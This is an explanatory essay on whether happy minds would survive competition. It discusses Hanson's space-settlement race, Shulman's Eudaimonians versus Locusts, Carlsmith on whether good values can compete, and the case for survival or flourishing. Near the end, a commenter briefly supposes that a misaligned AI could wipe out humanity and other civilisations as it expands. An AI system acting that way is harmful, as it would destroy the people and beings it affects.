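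In surveys, people around the world rate their happiness at 3.1 on average, on a scale from 1 to 4, which suggests that some happiness has been useful. But perhaps cheerfulness was useful mainly because it showed others that a person was healthy and popular, in which case an upload with no one to impress might do better without it. Anxious workers might make fewer mistakes, and joyful ones might waste time on creative ideas their employers didn't want. In the worst case Bostrom imagines, an upload's work feels like running up a steep treadmill, and its next break, which will also be its death, is 49 years away. If the most productive mood is instead "joyful eagerness", the same economy could be close to paradise. Bostrom doesn't claim to know which outcome is more likely.

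Gómez-Emilsson describes two extreme cases. In the luckiest universe, pleasure is the most efficient way to process information, so even pure replicators would fill the world with bliss without caring about it. In the unluckiest, suffering is the most efficient way. He thinks it is more likely that each is useful for some tasks, and he thinks we should find out which. He also thinks happy people are generally more motivated and productive, which would be encouraging if it also held for minds very unlike ours.

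Advanced minds might have no use for pleasure or pain. Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, chose its moves by estimating its chances of winning, and If Anyone Builds It argues that feelings would not have made it play better. The book's best guess is that efficient thinking doesn't require consciousness. It adds that many people in the 2000s wrongly expected AI to require a neuron-by-neuron copy of the human brain. AI's success without such a copy shows that some ways of thinking don't work like a brain, but it doesn't show that the most efficient ones involve no experience.

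Pearce's theory of consciousness holds that evolution gave us unified experiences because they solve some problems more efficiently than unconscious processes can. The theory relies on quantum effects in the brain, and Gómez-Emilsson, though sympathetic to it, says it seems very unlikely on its face because brains are too warm. If the theory were true, consciousness would survive competition because it is useful, but conscious beings would not necessarily feel good.

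Competition would also preserve only the kinds of happiness that helped minds compete. An economy might come to consist of minds that loved their work intensely but had never heard a joke or made a friend. Anyone who thinks a good life takes more than pleasant feelings would still consider this Bostrom's second scenario, though a hedonist could be satisfied with it.

A pessimist who predicts the end of happy minds must therefore assume that happiness uses more resources than it brings in through any gains in productivity and cooperation. The pessimist must also assume that fast-growing minds reliably pass on their indifference to happiness, and that nobody stops the competition or protects the losers. Millidge's more hopeful view requires AIs to remain close enough in power to need one another. It also requires cooperating minds to have real feelings and some concern for the feelings of others,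 which is harder to show than that they would keep agreements.

If happiness slowed growth by 0.001% per generation instead of 1%, the happy population would still have 49.8% of the total after 1,000 generations, which would leave plenty of time to act. After a million generations it would have 0.0045%, so a small slowdown only postpones the loss unless something changes in the meantime.

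## How much survival would caring about happiness cost?

A small disadvantage matters less if the competition ends before the losses add up. In space, the competition might end when settlers have claimed every star they can reach. *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) modelled the race to claim those stars and found that the settlers at the front would spend everything they had on going further and faster.

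### The race to settle space

In Hanson's model, a "seed" lands at an "oasis", such as a star, and grows into a colony that uses the star's resources to launch seeds at stars further out. Nothing travels faster than light, all settlers have the same technology, and an unclaimed star belongs to whoever gets there first. Hanson also assumes that settlers want different things, that nobody can make them all follow one plan, and that the race lasts long enough for the fastest strategies to take over at the front.

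Each colony decides how long to grow before launching, how fast and how far its seeds should fly, and how well to protect them from dust and cosmic rays. The number of new colonies it can expect to found is

*G* = *R* ÷ (*C* × *A*),

where *R* is its resources, *C* is the cost of a seed, and *A* is the number of seeds it has to launch for one to survive.

Suppose a colony has 1,000 units of resources and each seed takes 1 unit. If one seed in 100 survives, the colony founds ten others. A rival sends its seeds so much further that only one in 1,000 survives, and it founds one. The rival has fewer descendants, but they are further ahead, and after enough generations they are the only ones at the front. Any colony that expects more than one successor can trade the extra ones for speed. At the leading edge, *G* is therefore exactly 1, and on average only one of a colony's seeds founds another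 colony, however many it launches.

This leaves nothing for enjoyment. A frontier colony that kept 1% of its resources for music would have only 0.99 successors on average, so its descendants would gradually disappear from the front, like the eudaemonic agents with a 1% handicap.

It would make sense, though, to put enormous resources into better seeds. If a seed has a one-in-a-trillion chance of surviving its journey, halving the danger along the whole route raises the chance to one in a million. Armour that does this would be worth using even if each seed then took up to a million times as many resources to make.

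Hanson expects few settlers to stay behind the front, even though life may be easier there. Most who fall behind try to catch up, so the model allows for large quiet regions with vast unused resources. In a mailing-list discussion of the paper, Wei Dai suggested that competing regions might concentrate on their borders and leave their interiors almost untouched. Hanson doubted this would last long, but said someone would have to work out a model.

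In *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson (2008) described what life on the frontier of settlement might be like in a million years. He expected it to be as tough as the lives of most wild animals, with few luxuries, but thought settlers could still find happiness in it. Selection removes whatever slows settlers down, so those who enjoyed the journey without being slowed by it would do as well as those who felt nothing. He gave his assumptions at least a 5% chance of applying well to at least 5% of our descendants.

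### Shulman's reply

Carl Shulman argued in 2012 that a happy civilisation would have almost no disadvantage in this race. He imagined two civilisations that start expanding at about the same time into an otherwise empty universe. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with people who lead rich, happy lives, and the Locusts want only to expand as fast as possible. He argued that the Eudaimonians can expand at nearly full speed too, because they can wait until they have reached the most distant accessible galaxies before they use their resources to make anyone happy.

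Until then, they only have to carry instructions for producing happiness later. A probe that can build copies of itself in another galaxy already needs an advanced AI, star maps and a huge library of technical knowledge. Shulman estimated that the instructions might add one part in a billion to this data. Since the data would be only a small part of the probe's mass, the instructions might slow it by one part in a trillion. By the time the Locusts had travelled 10 billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would be 0.01 light-years behind.

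These numbers are illustrations, and larger penalties would matter more.

| Speed penalty | Distance behind after 10 billion light-years | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| One part in a trillion | 0.01 light-years | Less than four days' travel at nearly the speed of light |
| One part in a billion | 10 light-years | A little over twice the distance to the nearest star |
| One part in a million | 10,000 light-years | About a tenth of the width of the Milky Way |
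| One part in a hundred | 100 million light-years | About 40 times the distance to the Andromeda galaxy |

Shulman thought that luck would easily outweigh a lag of 0.01 light-years, since meteorites and uneven distances between stars would also delay probes. Suppose both civilisations send a probe from the same place to the same galaxy, and accidents make each arrival time follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of about a year. The Eudaimonians would still arrive first 49.7% of the time with a lag of four days, but almost never with a lag of ten years.

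Starting in a different place gives the slower side some protection. If the civilisations begin 10 light-years apart, the Eudaimonians have a 10 light-year head start towards the galaxies on their own side. At a penalty of one part in a trillion, the Locusts would need 10 trillion light-years to overtake them. The race would end long before that, because our universe is expanding and distant galaxies are receding too fast for anyone to reach. *Space races* (Sandberg 2018) uses a limit of about 15 billion light-years, even for travel at the speed of light. In an endless universe with no such limit, the Locusts would eventually overtake the Eudaimonians, surround them and take almost everything beyond.

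Sandberg is less reassuring about two groups that start from the same place. If each knows what the other is doing, the group with more resources can send a faster probe to every destination and claim them all. Eudaimonians who had spent some of their resources on happiness before the race might therefore lose everything.

However, extra resources add less and less speed as probes approach the speed of light. With perfect engines, a civilisation that uses half its mass as fuel and turns the other half into probes can launch them at 86.6% of the speed of light. Using 90% as fuel gives 99.5%, and using 99% gives 99.995%. Going from 90% to 99% adds only about half a percent more speed and leaves a tenth as much mass for probes. Dust may also set a maximum safe speed, and once both sides reach it, the richer one gains nothing by using more resources.

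### Would the plan survive the journey?

To keep up with the Locusts, the Eudaimonians would have to burn resources the same way, at least for a while. Shulman's examples of such waste include dismantling whole solar systems to build rockets with a tiny chance of reaching the frontier. The Eudaimonians would accept some waste if it increased the resources they could eventually use.

Suppose that a civilization that cares about happiness can burn one galaxy for speed, and that this gives it a 1% chance of beating the Locusts to all the galaxies still unclaimed. With 1,000 left, it can expect to gain ten galaxies for the one it burns. With 50 left, it can expect to gain only half a galaxy, so it should stop and fill the one it has with people, whereas the Locusts would burn a galaxy in both cases.

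Hanson replied to Shulman that this could work. A civilisation with a large share of the early frontier could end up with a large share of whatever resources nobody had burned, but it would need a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman answered that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human with that much patience.

The probes would also have to keep the same goals. As with Bostrom's uploads, checking for copying mistakes would help, and a probe could compare several copies of its instructions. If each of three copies has an independent one-in-a-million chance of being wrong, and the probe follows any two that agree, the chance that it follows wrong instructions is at most about three in a trillion. Having fewer generations would help too. Sandberg points out that Hanson's short hops between stars give evolution many generations to work on, while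 direct flights to distant galaxies would need only a few. Hanson assumes that nobody will be able to build a seed that makes such long flights quickly and reliably.

Checking copies protects the wording of a goal, but an intelligent probe might still reinterpret it. A commenter on Shulman's post worried that probes whose goals had changed could outcompete the others if the change gave them enough of an advantage. Another asked whether anyone knew how to write down "maximise welfare". Shulman said that choosing what the probes should eventually do was a separate problem, and suggested that they could obey later orders. But an enemy might try to forge those orders.

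The commenter who worried about altered goals also doubted that anyone would pay for happiness in a distant galaxy. Shulman replied that launching the first probes would take an enormous effort, and that a plan to send out Locusts would inspire few people to make it. Probes with a further purpose could send back scientific information or act as a buffer against aliens. The commenter suggested that investors might prefer private digital paradises, some of which could contain suffering. Shulman thought that people might pay for a little hedonium to make up for that suffering, as they now buy carbon offsets.

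The probes themselves might suffer. The commenter argued that if running out of energy felt like starving to death, the misery of failed probes could outweigh the happiness that successful ones produced. Shulman answered that a probe would consist mostly of fuel, engines and shielding, with little room for a mind. Even if a trillion probes failed for each one that succeeded, and each contained a mind that suffered for an hour, the total would be 10^12 hours of suffering. By the earlier estimate that one star could support 10^25 minds, one happy star system could produce 10^25 hours of happiness in its first hour. Locust probes might suffer just as much without producing any happiness afterwards.

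Shulman's argument does not favour rich lives over simpler forms of happiness. Another commenter asked how Eudaimonians would do against utilitarians who filled the universe with utilitronium. The utilitarians could use the same plan and travel just as fast.

### Can good values copy whatever wins?

In a July 2025 talk, *Can goodness compete?*, Carlsmith asked the same question about competition in general. He uses "goodness" to mean things like joy, beauty, consciousness and concern for the weak. Like Bostrom and Alexander, he worries that competition may remove whatever doesn't contribute to power.

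Carlsmith first sets aside the question of whether human workers can compete with advanced AI. He thinks they can't in the long run, but that human values could survive anyway. Parents who hire a security guard don't have to be good at fighting, because the guard works for them. Similarly, AIs could do all the work on behalf of people. Getting AIs to pursue good values may be difficult and expensive, but he thinks a problem would remain even if engineers managed it.

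Rivals may also waste resources on a contest they would all prefer to avoid, such as an arms race. Carlsmith is more hopeful about this, because everyone gains from an agreement and advanced civilisations may be better at making agreements that last. He thinks "Meditations on Moloch" doesn't distinguish such contests clearly enough from the harder problem of good values losing because of what they require or forbid.

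The hopeful answer to the harder problem is the strategy-stealing assumption, a term Carlsmith takes from the AI researcher Paul Christiano. Under this assumption, agents with good values have no built-in disadvantage, because they can copy whatever strategy works for their rivals. A utilitarian competing with an AI that wants only to make paperclips could do everything the AI does until the end, then make happy minds instead of paperclips. Shulman's reply to Hanson applies the assumption to space.

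Carlsmith lists several ways the assumption might fail. The last column of the table is about whether putting off happiness until after the race would help.

| Possible disadvantage | Example | Would waiting help? |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals don't mind what the winning strategy uses up | Locusts burn a galaxy to travel 1% faster | Partly, but there may be little left to enjoy |
| Good agents refuse to do certain things | They won't lie, cheat or steal | No, unless they give up their principles |
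| The winning strategy is itself harmful | The most efficient society depends on exploitation or tyranny | No, because the harm happens during the race |
| Good agents have something fragile to protect | Biological humans need looking after | Partly, if the humans have somewhere safe to wait |
| Good agents try to keep their values from changing | Rivals that don't care what their successors want save the expense | No, because a longer wait needs more protection |
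| Some values are easier to spread | Rivals win more converts | No |
| Good agents stop to think | Reckless rivals act first | Partly, but some mistakes may be permanent |

The Locust case shows that two civilisations can do equally well in the race but very differently afterwards. Suppose there are 1,000 galaxies to claim, and that keeping up means burning 90% of what each side claims. If the Eudaimonians and the paperclip-maker claim 500 galaxies each, each has the equivalent of 50 left to use. Both would be better off if they agreed to go slowly and keep 500 each.

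Locusts have no such reason to agree, because they don't mind burning galaxies. If they care only about how many they claim, they might accept a deal that gives them more than 500. The Eudaimonians, who expect to end up with 50 usable galaxies if they race, would be better off with 51 untouched ones even if the Locusts took the other 949. In ForeCast's *Consciousness and Competition*, a later podcast interview, Carlsmith says more generally that people who want to use the resources would have the weaker bargaining position.

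In this example, caring about happiness doesn't make the Eudaimonians any worse at surviving. They claim as much territory as the Locusts but lose most of the happiness they wanted it for. Carlsmith can therefore be right to worry even if Shulman is right that they would be almost equally competitive.

#### How likely are Locusts?

When an audience member questioned his argument, Carlsmith admitted that choosing Locusts was a little unfair, because he could pick whichever values would be hardest for good values to compete with, and real competition might never produce them. But he also thinks selection may gradually push agents toward such values. An agent that starts to value growth or power for its own sake may gain a slight advantage over one that values them only as a means.

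Intelligence might not correct this. If there are moral truths, a sufficiently intelligent Locust might discover that happiness is good and feel some wish to promote it. Carlsmith argues in the ForeCast interview that competition could still favour minds in which this wish was weaker. He also thinks a successful competitor would be far more intelligent than real locusts, which don't plan ahead or build spaceships. Someone who valued only the survival of intelligence might therefore be content with a universe of Locusts.

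Even that isn't certain. An audience member at the talk suggested that the most efficient Locust might be a superintelligence that released something mindless to consume each new galaxy. Carlsmith thought this was possible, though he expected competition to favour intelligence if the mindless thing had to fight rivals or deal with new problems.

Carlsmith concludes that the best futures would probably require strict limits on competition from Locust-like values, perhaps through something like Bostrom's singleton. He finds this frightening, and compares it to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children so that none of them could overthrow him. Limits at home also wouldn't protect us from alien Locusts. He thinks we would lose to a fully grown alien civilisation of this kind, or get caught in a wasteful arms race with it, but he guesses that life is so rare that we won't meet one.

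By the time of the ForeCast interview, he regretted the word "locust" because it makes the other side sound like a pest. He agreed that everyone else might form a coalition against a group that refused any deal, but he wanted agreements to include as many groups as possible. Some who like growth for its own sake might also like other things and be willing to trade.

### Could a happy galaxy defend itself?

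A civilisation that stops racing so that it can enjoy what it has claimed becomes an attractive target. One commenter on the EA Forum thought Carlsmith had overestimated the danger, and put the chance that defenders would have the advantage in space at about 80%. On that view, doing nothing about Locusts would lose about 20% of the future's value on average.

The commenter reasoned that everything in space is far away and takes a lot of resources to reach quickly. Whoever arrives first can use a small part of the resources for defences, and an attacker would need far more to overcome them. The figure of 20% is based on losing the whole future if attackers have the advantage and none of it if they don't, so it leaves out any galaxies that the Locusts reach first. If the Locusts claimed half the galaxies, the Eudaimonians could expect to keep only 80% of the other half, or 40% of the total.

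Hanson also assumes that conquering a settled star usually isn't worth the effort, though he thinks that long-range weapons might still destroy one. Sandberg adds that defenders who can turn matter into energy could deter invaders by threatening to waste everything they own before it could be taken, which would leave an invader worse off than if it had stayed at home. He notes that this fails against invaders who want something other than resources. The threat might even attract a Locust that liked to see resources burn. It is also a strange threat for Eudaimonians to make, since carrying it out would destroy the home of the people they wanted to protect.

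Defence may be harder for a civilisation that uses its resources well. The most efficient structures for supporting minds could be enormous and too slow to dodge a weapon. Shulman pointed out that a civilisation might want to use its energy slowly over trillions of years, because a colder universe would let it do more computation with the same energy. If it couldn't count on holding its territory that long, it could use the energy sooner, but it would support fewer happy lives.

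A civilisation might not have to guard against distant enemies for ever, though. Sandberg assumes that after about 100 billion years, the expansion of the universe will have carried clusters of galaxies permanently out of one another's reach. A civilisation that survived until then would be safe from attack from other clusters but would still need peace within its own.

The EA Forum commenter suggested that people with good values might also fail to copy a winning strategy if they wanted time to think or to set up safeguards everywhere, because others could rush to launch probes and leave them behind. But launching early isn't always an advantage. Sandberg calculated that on a journey of a billion light-years at close to the speed of light, it is worth waiting a year for a probe that is faster by one part in a billion.

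The other possibility is vacuum decay, in which empty space collapses into a more stable state. The collapse spreads at almost the speed of light and destroys everything it reaches. Physicists don't know whether anyone could cause this deliberately, but the commenter put the chance at about 40%. If so, a small group could destroy a civilisation it could never conquer, and ordinary defences would be useless.

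### When the cost is negligible, moderate or total

The Eudaimonians' loss depends mainly on how far behind they fall, how much they must burn to keep up, and whether they can hold what they claim. Suppose again that they and the Locusts race for 1,000 galaxies, this time from the same place and with equal resources. With no disadvantage, the Eudaimonians would expect to claim 500. The first three rows of the table use Shulman's penalty of one part in a trillion and arrival times that vary by about a year. The third row also uses the commenter's figure, interpreted here as a 20% chance that attackers eventually take everything.

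| Conditions | Galaxies the Eudaimonians keep, on average | Equivalent left for happy lives |
|---|---|---|
| Little burning and secure defences | 497 | Nearly 497 |
| Secure defences, but both sides burn 90% | 497 | 50 |
| Little burning, but a 20% chance of losing everything | 398 | Nearly 398 |
| The Locusts arrive ten years earlier on average | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |

In the first row, caring about happiness barely reduces survival. The second row is nearly as good for survival but terrible for happiness. In the third, survival and happiness both fall moderately, although some of that risk would come from having enemies at all and not from caring about happiness.

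The result in the last row requires only a disadvantage larger than the random variation in arrival times. Even if the Eudaimonians' probes reached every galaxy first, their descendants' goals could change so that they no longer wanted to make anyone happy, which would produce the same result. If the reachable universe had no limit, even the smallest lasting disadvantage would eventually leave the Eudaimonians with almost nothing beyond their early territory.

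Starting with a larger share of the frontier would help the Eudaimonians in the first three rows. If they began with 99% of it and the Locusts couldn't overtake them, the Locusts would claim only about 10 galaxies. But a small group of Locusts with a lasting speed advantage could still take nearly everything. Sandberg refers to earlier work on how a civilisation could use a small fraction of one solar system to send self-copying probes to every reachable galaxy. To stop such a group, the Eudaimonians would have to prevent the launch or use their greater wealth to build faster probes.

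## Should survival come first and happiness later?

The Eudaimonians had to wait before making anyone happy, because their rivals would otherwise have claimed the galaxies first. A civilisation without rivals might also wait, to make itself safe first. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom estimated how much happiness a delay would lose, and concluded that even a utilitarian who values only happiness should put safety before speed.

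The Virgo Supercluster, a group of galaxies that includes our own, has roughly 10^13 stars. If each star can support 10^25 minds, as estimated earlier, 10^38 minds could be alive at once. If a life lasts a century, every century of delay loses 10^38 lives, or about 10^29 a second. Even if only biological humans could live there, with ten billion around each star, the loss would be more than ten trillion lives a second.

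This looks like an overwhelming reason to hurry. But suppose the happy future could last a billion years. A delay of 10 million years would lose 1% of it, and so would a one-percentage-point increase in the chance that it never begins. Galaxies last for billions of years, and our choices are unlikely to delay settlement by more than decades, so Bostrom thinks that even a slight change in the risk matters more than the date. He calculates that reducing the risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years. (By "waste" Bostrom meant the cost of delay. As a reference entry also called *Astronomical waste* notes, later writers often use the phrase for the much larger loss if expansion fails altogether.)

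So for a very long time, someone who values only happiness should act much like someone who values survival. The two would still disagree about what counts as surviving. Bostrom's existential risks include anything that would permanently and drastically limit what intelligent life can achieve. For a hedonist, that includes a permanent loss of feeling.

People who value friendship or beauty as well as pleasure can accept the same argument if they think more good lives are better and later lives count as much as earlier ones. It works less well for people who care only about those who are alive now or will exist anyway. For them, extinction is bad mainly because each person alive would lose about 40 years of life. Bostrom compares this loss to ongoing disasters such as poverty and disease. People with this view also have a reason to hurry if medicine might keep some of today's people alive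 long enough to enjoy the settled universe.

For example, suppose a ten-year delay would cut the risk of extinction from 20% to 15%, but 8% of the people who would otherwise live long enough to see the happy future would die of old age during it. Without the delay, everyone who would live long enough has an 80% chance of seeing that future. With the delay, their average chance is 0.85 × 0.92, or about 78%. A total utilitarian would wait, but someone who cared only about people alive today would not.

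### How much should a civilisation spend on safety?

A civilisation also has to divide its resources between safety and happiness while it waits. The following model is an illustration with invented numbers. Each year, the civilisation spends a share *x* of its resources on safety and the rest on happiness. Its yearly risk of ending is

*r* = *r*₀ · exp(−*kx*),

where *r*₀ is the risk if it spends nothing on safety and *k* measures how well safety spending works. (The function exp raises the number *e*, about 2.718, to the power in the brackets.) With a constant yearly risk *r*, the civilisation lasts 1/*r* years on average, so its expected total happiness is

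*H* = (1 − *x*) · exp(*kx*) ÷ *r*₀.

Spending more on safety makes the civilisation last longer but leaves less happiness in each year. As *x* rises, expected life grows at a proportional rate of *k*, and yearly happiness falls at a proportional rate of 1/(1 − *x*). Total happiness is greatest when these rates are equal, at *x* = 1 − 1/*k*. If *k* is 1 or less, safety spending is so ineffective that the civilisation should spend nothing on it. The table uses *k* = 4 and a starting risk of 1% a year.

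| Share spent on safety | Yearly risk | Expected years | Happiness per year | Expected total happiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1% | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| 25% | 0.37% | 272 | 0.75 | 204 |
| 50% | 0.14% | 739 | 0.5 | 369 |
| 75% | 0.05% | 2,009 | 0.25 | 502 |
| 90% | 0.03% | 3,660 | 0.1 | 366 |
| 100% | 0.02% | 5,460 | 0 | 0 |

Total happiness is highest when the civilisation spends 75% of its resources on safety. It then lasts twenty times as long as it would with no safety spending and is a quarter as happy each year, so it has about five times as much happiness overall. Someone who cared only about survival would spend everything on safety, and the civilisation would last 5,460 years with no happiness.

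The best share to spend on safety doesn't depend on *r*₀. A civilisation that faced ten times the danger would have a much shorter future, but safety spending would lengthen that future by the same factor as it would for the safer civilisation.

The civilisation in the model has no reason to put happiness off, either. It spends a quarter of its resources on happiness from the first year and never changes the proportion, because its prospects are the same every year.

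That changes if the civilisation knows when it will end, perhaps because its star is dying and it can't leave. Safety spending protects only future happiness, and less of that remains as the end approaches. If *V* is the total happiness the civilisation can still expect, the best share to spend on safety at any moment is ln(*k* · *r*₀ · *V*) ÷ *k*, or zero if that is negative (ln is the natural logarithm, the inverse of exp).

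| Years until the known end | Best share to spend on safety |
|---|---|
| No known end | 75% |
| 2,460 | 70% |
| 440 | 50% |
| 100 | 25% |
| 29 or fewer | 0% |

This civilisation should stop guarding itself in its last 29 years and enjoy what is left, even though it still has a 1% chance of ending early each year.

A temporary danger has the opposite effect. Suppose the risk lasts only a century and a million safe, happy years follow. Raising safety spending from 75% to 100% during the dangerous century would sacrifice about 25 years' worth of full happiness, but it would raise the chance of surviving the century from 95% to 98%, which is worth about 30,000 years of happiness. In this case, survival should come first and happiness later.

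### What if the danger never passes?

Many people who want to reduce the risk of extinction also think the risk is high. Thorstad (2023) argues in *High risk, low reward* that a high risk weakens the case for reducing it if the risk continues. Surviving this century would then be less valuable, because people would probably not last much longer.

Suppose the risk of extinction is 20% in every century. If we were sure to survive this one, we could expect five centuries in all. Reducing this century's risk by one percentage point is therefore worth 1% of five centuries, or five years, which is far less than Bostrom's 10 million years. Even removing this century's risk completely would add only one century on average, whatever the risk is, as long as it is the same in every century.

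The result changes if later centuries are safer:

| Risk this century | Risk in each later century | Worth of reducing this century's risk by one percentage point |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 5 years |
| 20% | 1% | 100 years |
| 20% | One in a million | 1 million years |

The "time of perils" hypothesis is that risk is high now but will soon fall to a low level. The table shows that risk has to fall very far before safety today is worth millions of years. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, considers the hypothesis the way to reconcile high risk with the enormous value of reducing it, but thinks the arguments for it that don't appeal to AI are too weak. An argument that appeals to AI might be that a superintelligence could protect civilisation permanently.

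Thorstad's point also applies to the safety-share model, in which one generation's sacrifice can be worth about five times as much if later generations make it too. If a civilisation spends 75% on safety for one year and nothing afterwards, it gives up 0.75 units of happiness and gains 0.95, so the spending is barely worthwhile. If its successors will keep up the spending for ever, the same year of safety gains about 4.8.

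*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead's view that it would be overconfident to assign either a very high or a very low probability to humanity surviving for a billion years. Even a modest chance of such a long future greatly increases humanity's expected lifespan. If there were a 10% chance of lasting a billion years after this century, reducing this century's risk by one percentage point would add about a million years to that expected lifespan. If the chance were one in a million, the same reduction would add only about ten years. So Thorstad's argument is strong against people who are nearly certain that the danger will continue, but much weaker against those who are unsure.

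The same reply suggests that a constant risk might be far below 0.1% a year, because the economist Yew-Kwang Ng thinks that figure is at least ten times too high. But a risk ten times lower would raise the average length of the future only from 1,000 years to about 10,000. Thorstad (2024) argues in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that correcting three common errors in such calculations also puts the value of reducing risk well below leading estimates.

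High continuing risk favours making people happy now. If Thorstad is right, we should not necessarily switch from protecting the distant future to improving it, because a civilisation that ends in 500 years loses the benefit of any improvements too.

### Surviving or flourishing

Others accept that the future could be very long but deny that survival should take priority. *Better Futures* (MacAskill 2025), a series partly co-written with Fin Moorhouse and Philip Trammell, distinguishes Surviving from Flourishing. It estimates the expected value of the future as *S* × *F*, where *S* is the chance that we survive this century and *F* is the value of the future if we do, as a fraction of the best we could realistically achieve.

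MacAskill gives an example, close to his own view, in which the chance of survival is 80% and the future achieves 10% of its possible value.

| Change | *S* × *F* | Expected value | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 × 0.1 | 0.08 | |
| Perfect survival | 1 × 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Perfect quality | 0.8 × 1 | 0.80 | 0.72 |

If the risk is 20% and the quality is 10%, meaning survivors would achieve 10% of the possible value, perfect quality adds 36 times as much as perfect survival. Raising the quality to 12.5% would do as much good as removing all the risk. According to a comment on *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival*, if the quality is 10%, there is more to gain from improving it than from improving survival as long as the risk this century is below 90%. But if the quality is 90% and the risk is still 20%, perfect survival would add 0.18 and perfect quality only 0.08.

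These figures measure the scale of each problem, or how much there is to gain by solving it. MacAskill also considers how neglected each problem is and how tractable, meaning how much progress extra work would bring. Almost everyone wants to avoid being killed. He and Trammell use the values the US government puts on its citizens' lives to calculate that Americans would pay over a trillion dollars to avoid a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe that killed everyone in the country. They guess that work on flourishing is 10 to 100 times more neglected than work on survival, since hardly anyone would pay to make sure that distant galaxies are put to good use.

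However, MacAskill and Trammell think it is 10 to 100 times less tractable. One government can stockpile protective equipment against a pandemic, but deciding who owns other star systems requires many countries to agree. Many of these decisions are also years away, and AI may be able to handle them better than we can. Their main reason for hope is that work on AI safety once seemed hopeless too, and became easier after people built up the field.

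They estimate that the scale of flourishing is about 100 times that of survival, and think that neglectedness and tractability roughly cancel out. Taken literally, this would make flourishing about 100 times more important, but they conclude only that it is at least comparable in priority to survival. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* says that, by MacAskill's reasoning, flourishing could be astronomically more important. The more cautious conclusion is sensible, since nobody has good evidence about how much one person's work can improve a future millions of years away.

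#### Which futures would we save?

Survival may also be worth less than it seems because the worlds most at risk of catastrophe are often the worst run. MacAskill and Trammell imagine that we are equally likely to live in either of two worlds. The well-run world has a 2% risk of catastrophe and would achieve 19% of its possible value. The badly run one has a 38% risk and would achieve only 1%. The average value achieved across the two is 10%. But if we learn that we have prevented a catastrophe, there is a 95% chance that we live in the badly run world, so we should expect the future we saved to achieve only 1.9% of its possible value.

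Intelligence might also return without us. MacAskill thinks it more likely than not that if humans died out and most other mammals survived, another species would eventually build a civilisation. If none did, he puts the chance of aliens settling our part of the universe at about 50%. If these guesses are right, preventing human extinction could be worth about 75% less than we would otherwise think. This should reassure anyone who wants intelligence to survive but doesn't mind whether it is human.

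Another comment on *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival* warns that a misaligned AI that wiped us out could also wipe out other civilisations as it expanded at nearly the speed of light. Our extinction could then be much worse than just leaving our part of the universe empty.

### Why a near-best future may be a narrow target

The case for flourishing depends on the claim that survivors would probably fall far short of what they could achieve. In "No Easy Eutopia", Moorhouse and MacAskill call a future near-best if it has at least 90% of the value of the best feasible one. They measure value by comparing gambles, so a future is half as good as the best if having it for certain is as good as a 50% chance of the best and a 50% chance of extinction.

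"No Easy Eutopia" describes a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion free and wonderfully happy people, with no war and very little suffering even among animals. This future could still lose most of the possible value. If bigger populations are better, a hundred billion people is far fewer than there could be. If digital minds matter, the inhabitants might own them as property and give them much worse lives than they could have. If only pleasure matters, people who fill their lives with art and friendship waste resources that could have made hedonium, matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible.

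Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that the value of a future might be the product of several factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity. If six factors score 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87, the average is 0.78 but the product is only 0.02. With five independent factors, each equally likely to score anything from 0 to 1, the average future would have a value of about 0.03. On this model, an unfeeling civilisation would score zero for happiness, so its total value would be zero whatever else it achieved.

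The low values come from assuming that no factor can compensate for another, as when we multiplied the scores of Goertzel's imaginary futures instead of adding them. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* also objects that scores between 0 and 1 leave out futures that are worse than nothing. Allowing negative scores would not solve this, because two negative factors would multiply to a positive value.

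#### Views that make the target wider

Total utilitarians, including hedonistic ones, are committed to the view that value keeps rising in proportion to the resources used well. On this view, few possible futures would achieve most of the possible value. We could affect about 20 billion galaxies, so a perfect civilisation that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one part in 20 billion of the possible value. To come close to the maximum, settlers would have to spread to nearly all of these galaxies and use nearly all the resources there in almost exactly the best way.

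If value has an upper limit and the common-sense utopia is already close to it, survival would be most of what matters. But Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that only some versions of the view that value has an upper limit make a near-best future easy to reach.

There may be so many aliens that anything we do makes only a tiny difference to the universe's total. If the limit applies to that total, value still rises almost in proportion to what we add, because we change the total so little. To avoid this, the limit has to apply to the difference we make.

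How the view treats suffering also matters. Suppose it puts separate limits on good and bad, and one star system of happy people gets halfway to the limit on good. If bad things count equally, one star system of miserable people gets halfway to the limit on bad. A civilisation with 10^22 happy star systems and one miserable one would lose half its value. The target is again narrow, because the civilisation has to prevent almost all suffering.

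Many futures count as nearly as good as possible if the view subtracts the bad from the good before applying the limit, because 10^22 happy star systems then easily outweigh one miserable one. But a universe in which vast amounts of happiness and misery exactly cancelled would be as bad as extinction, and adding a single happy star system could make it nearly as good as possible. Moorhouse and MacAskill find this hard to believe. They also note that if there is no limit to how bad suffering can make a future, even a small chance of a terrible future could make extinction preferable.

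Their arguments give total utilitarians good reason to expect a future that falls far short of the best possible one. But people who find the common-sense utopia nearly ideal may be more willing to accept an untidy moral theory than to give up that judgement. A future that falls short also need not be bleak. In the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse points out that even our world with all harm and pain removed might have only a tiny fraction of the value that is possible.

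### Would happiness still be possible later?

Putting happiness off makes sense only if people will still be able to choose it later. Our goals might change during Bostrom's 10 million years. Suppose each year of waiting carries a one-in-100-million chance that somebody permanently gives civilisation a worthless goal. Over 10 million years, the chance of this is nearly 10%. A hedonist who waited that long to reduce the risk of extinction by one percentage point would lose more expected happiness than they gained.

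Lock-in is the danger that some feature of civilisation becomes settled for an extremely long time. MacAskill prefers the term "persistent path-dependence", which also covers events that strongly influence the long-term outcome without fixing it. He compares history to a roulette wheel, where the ball moves unpredictably but ends up in one slot.

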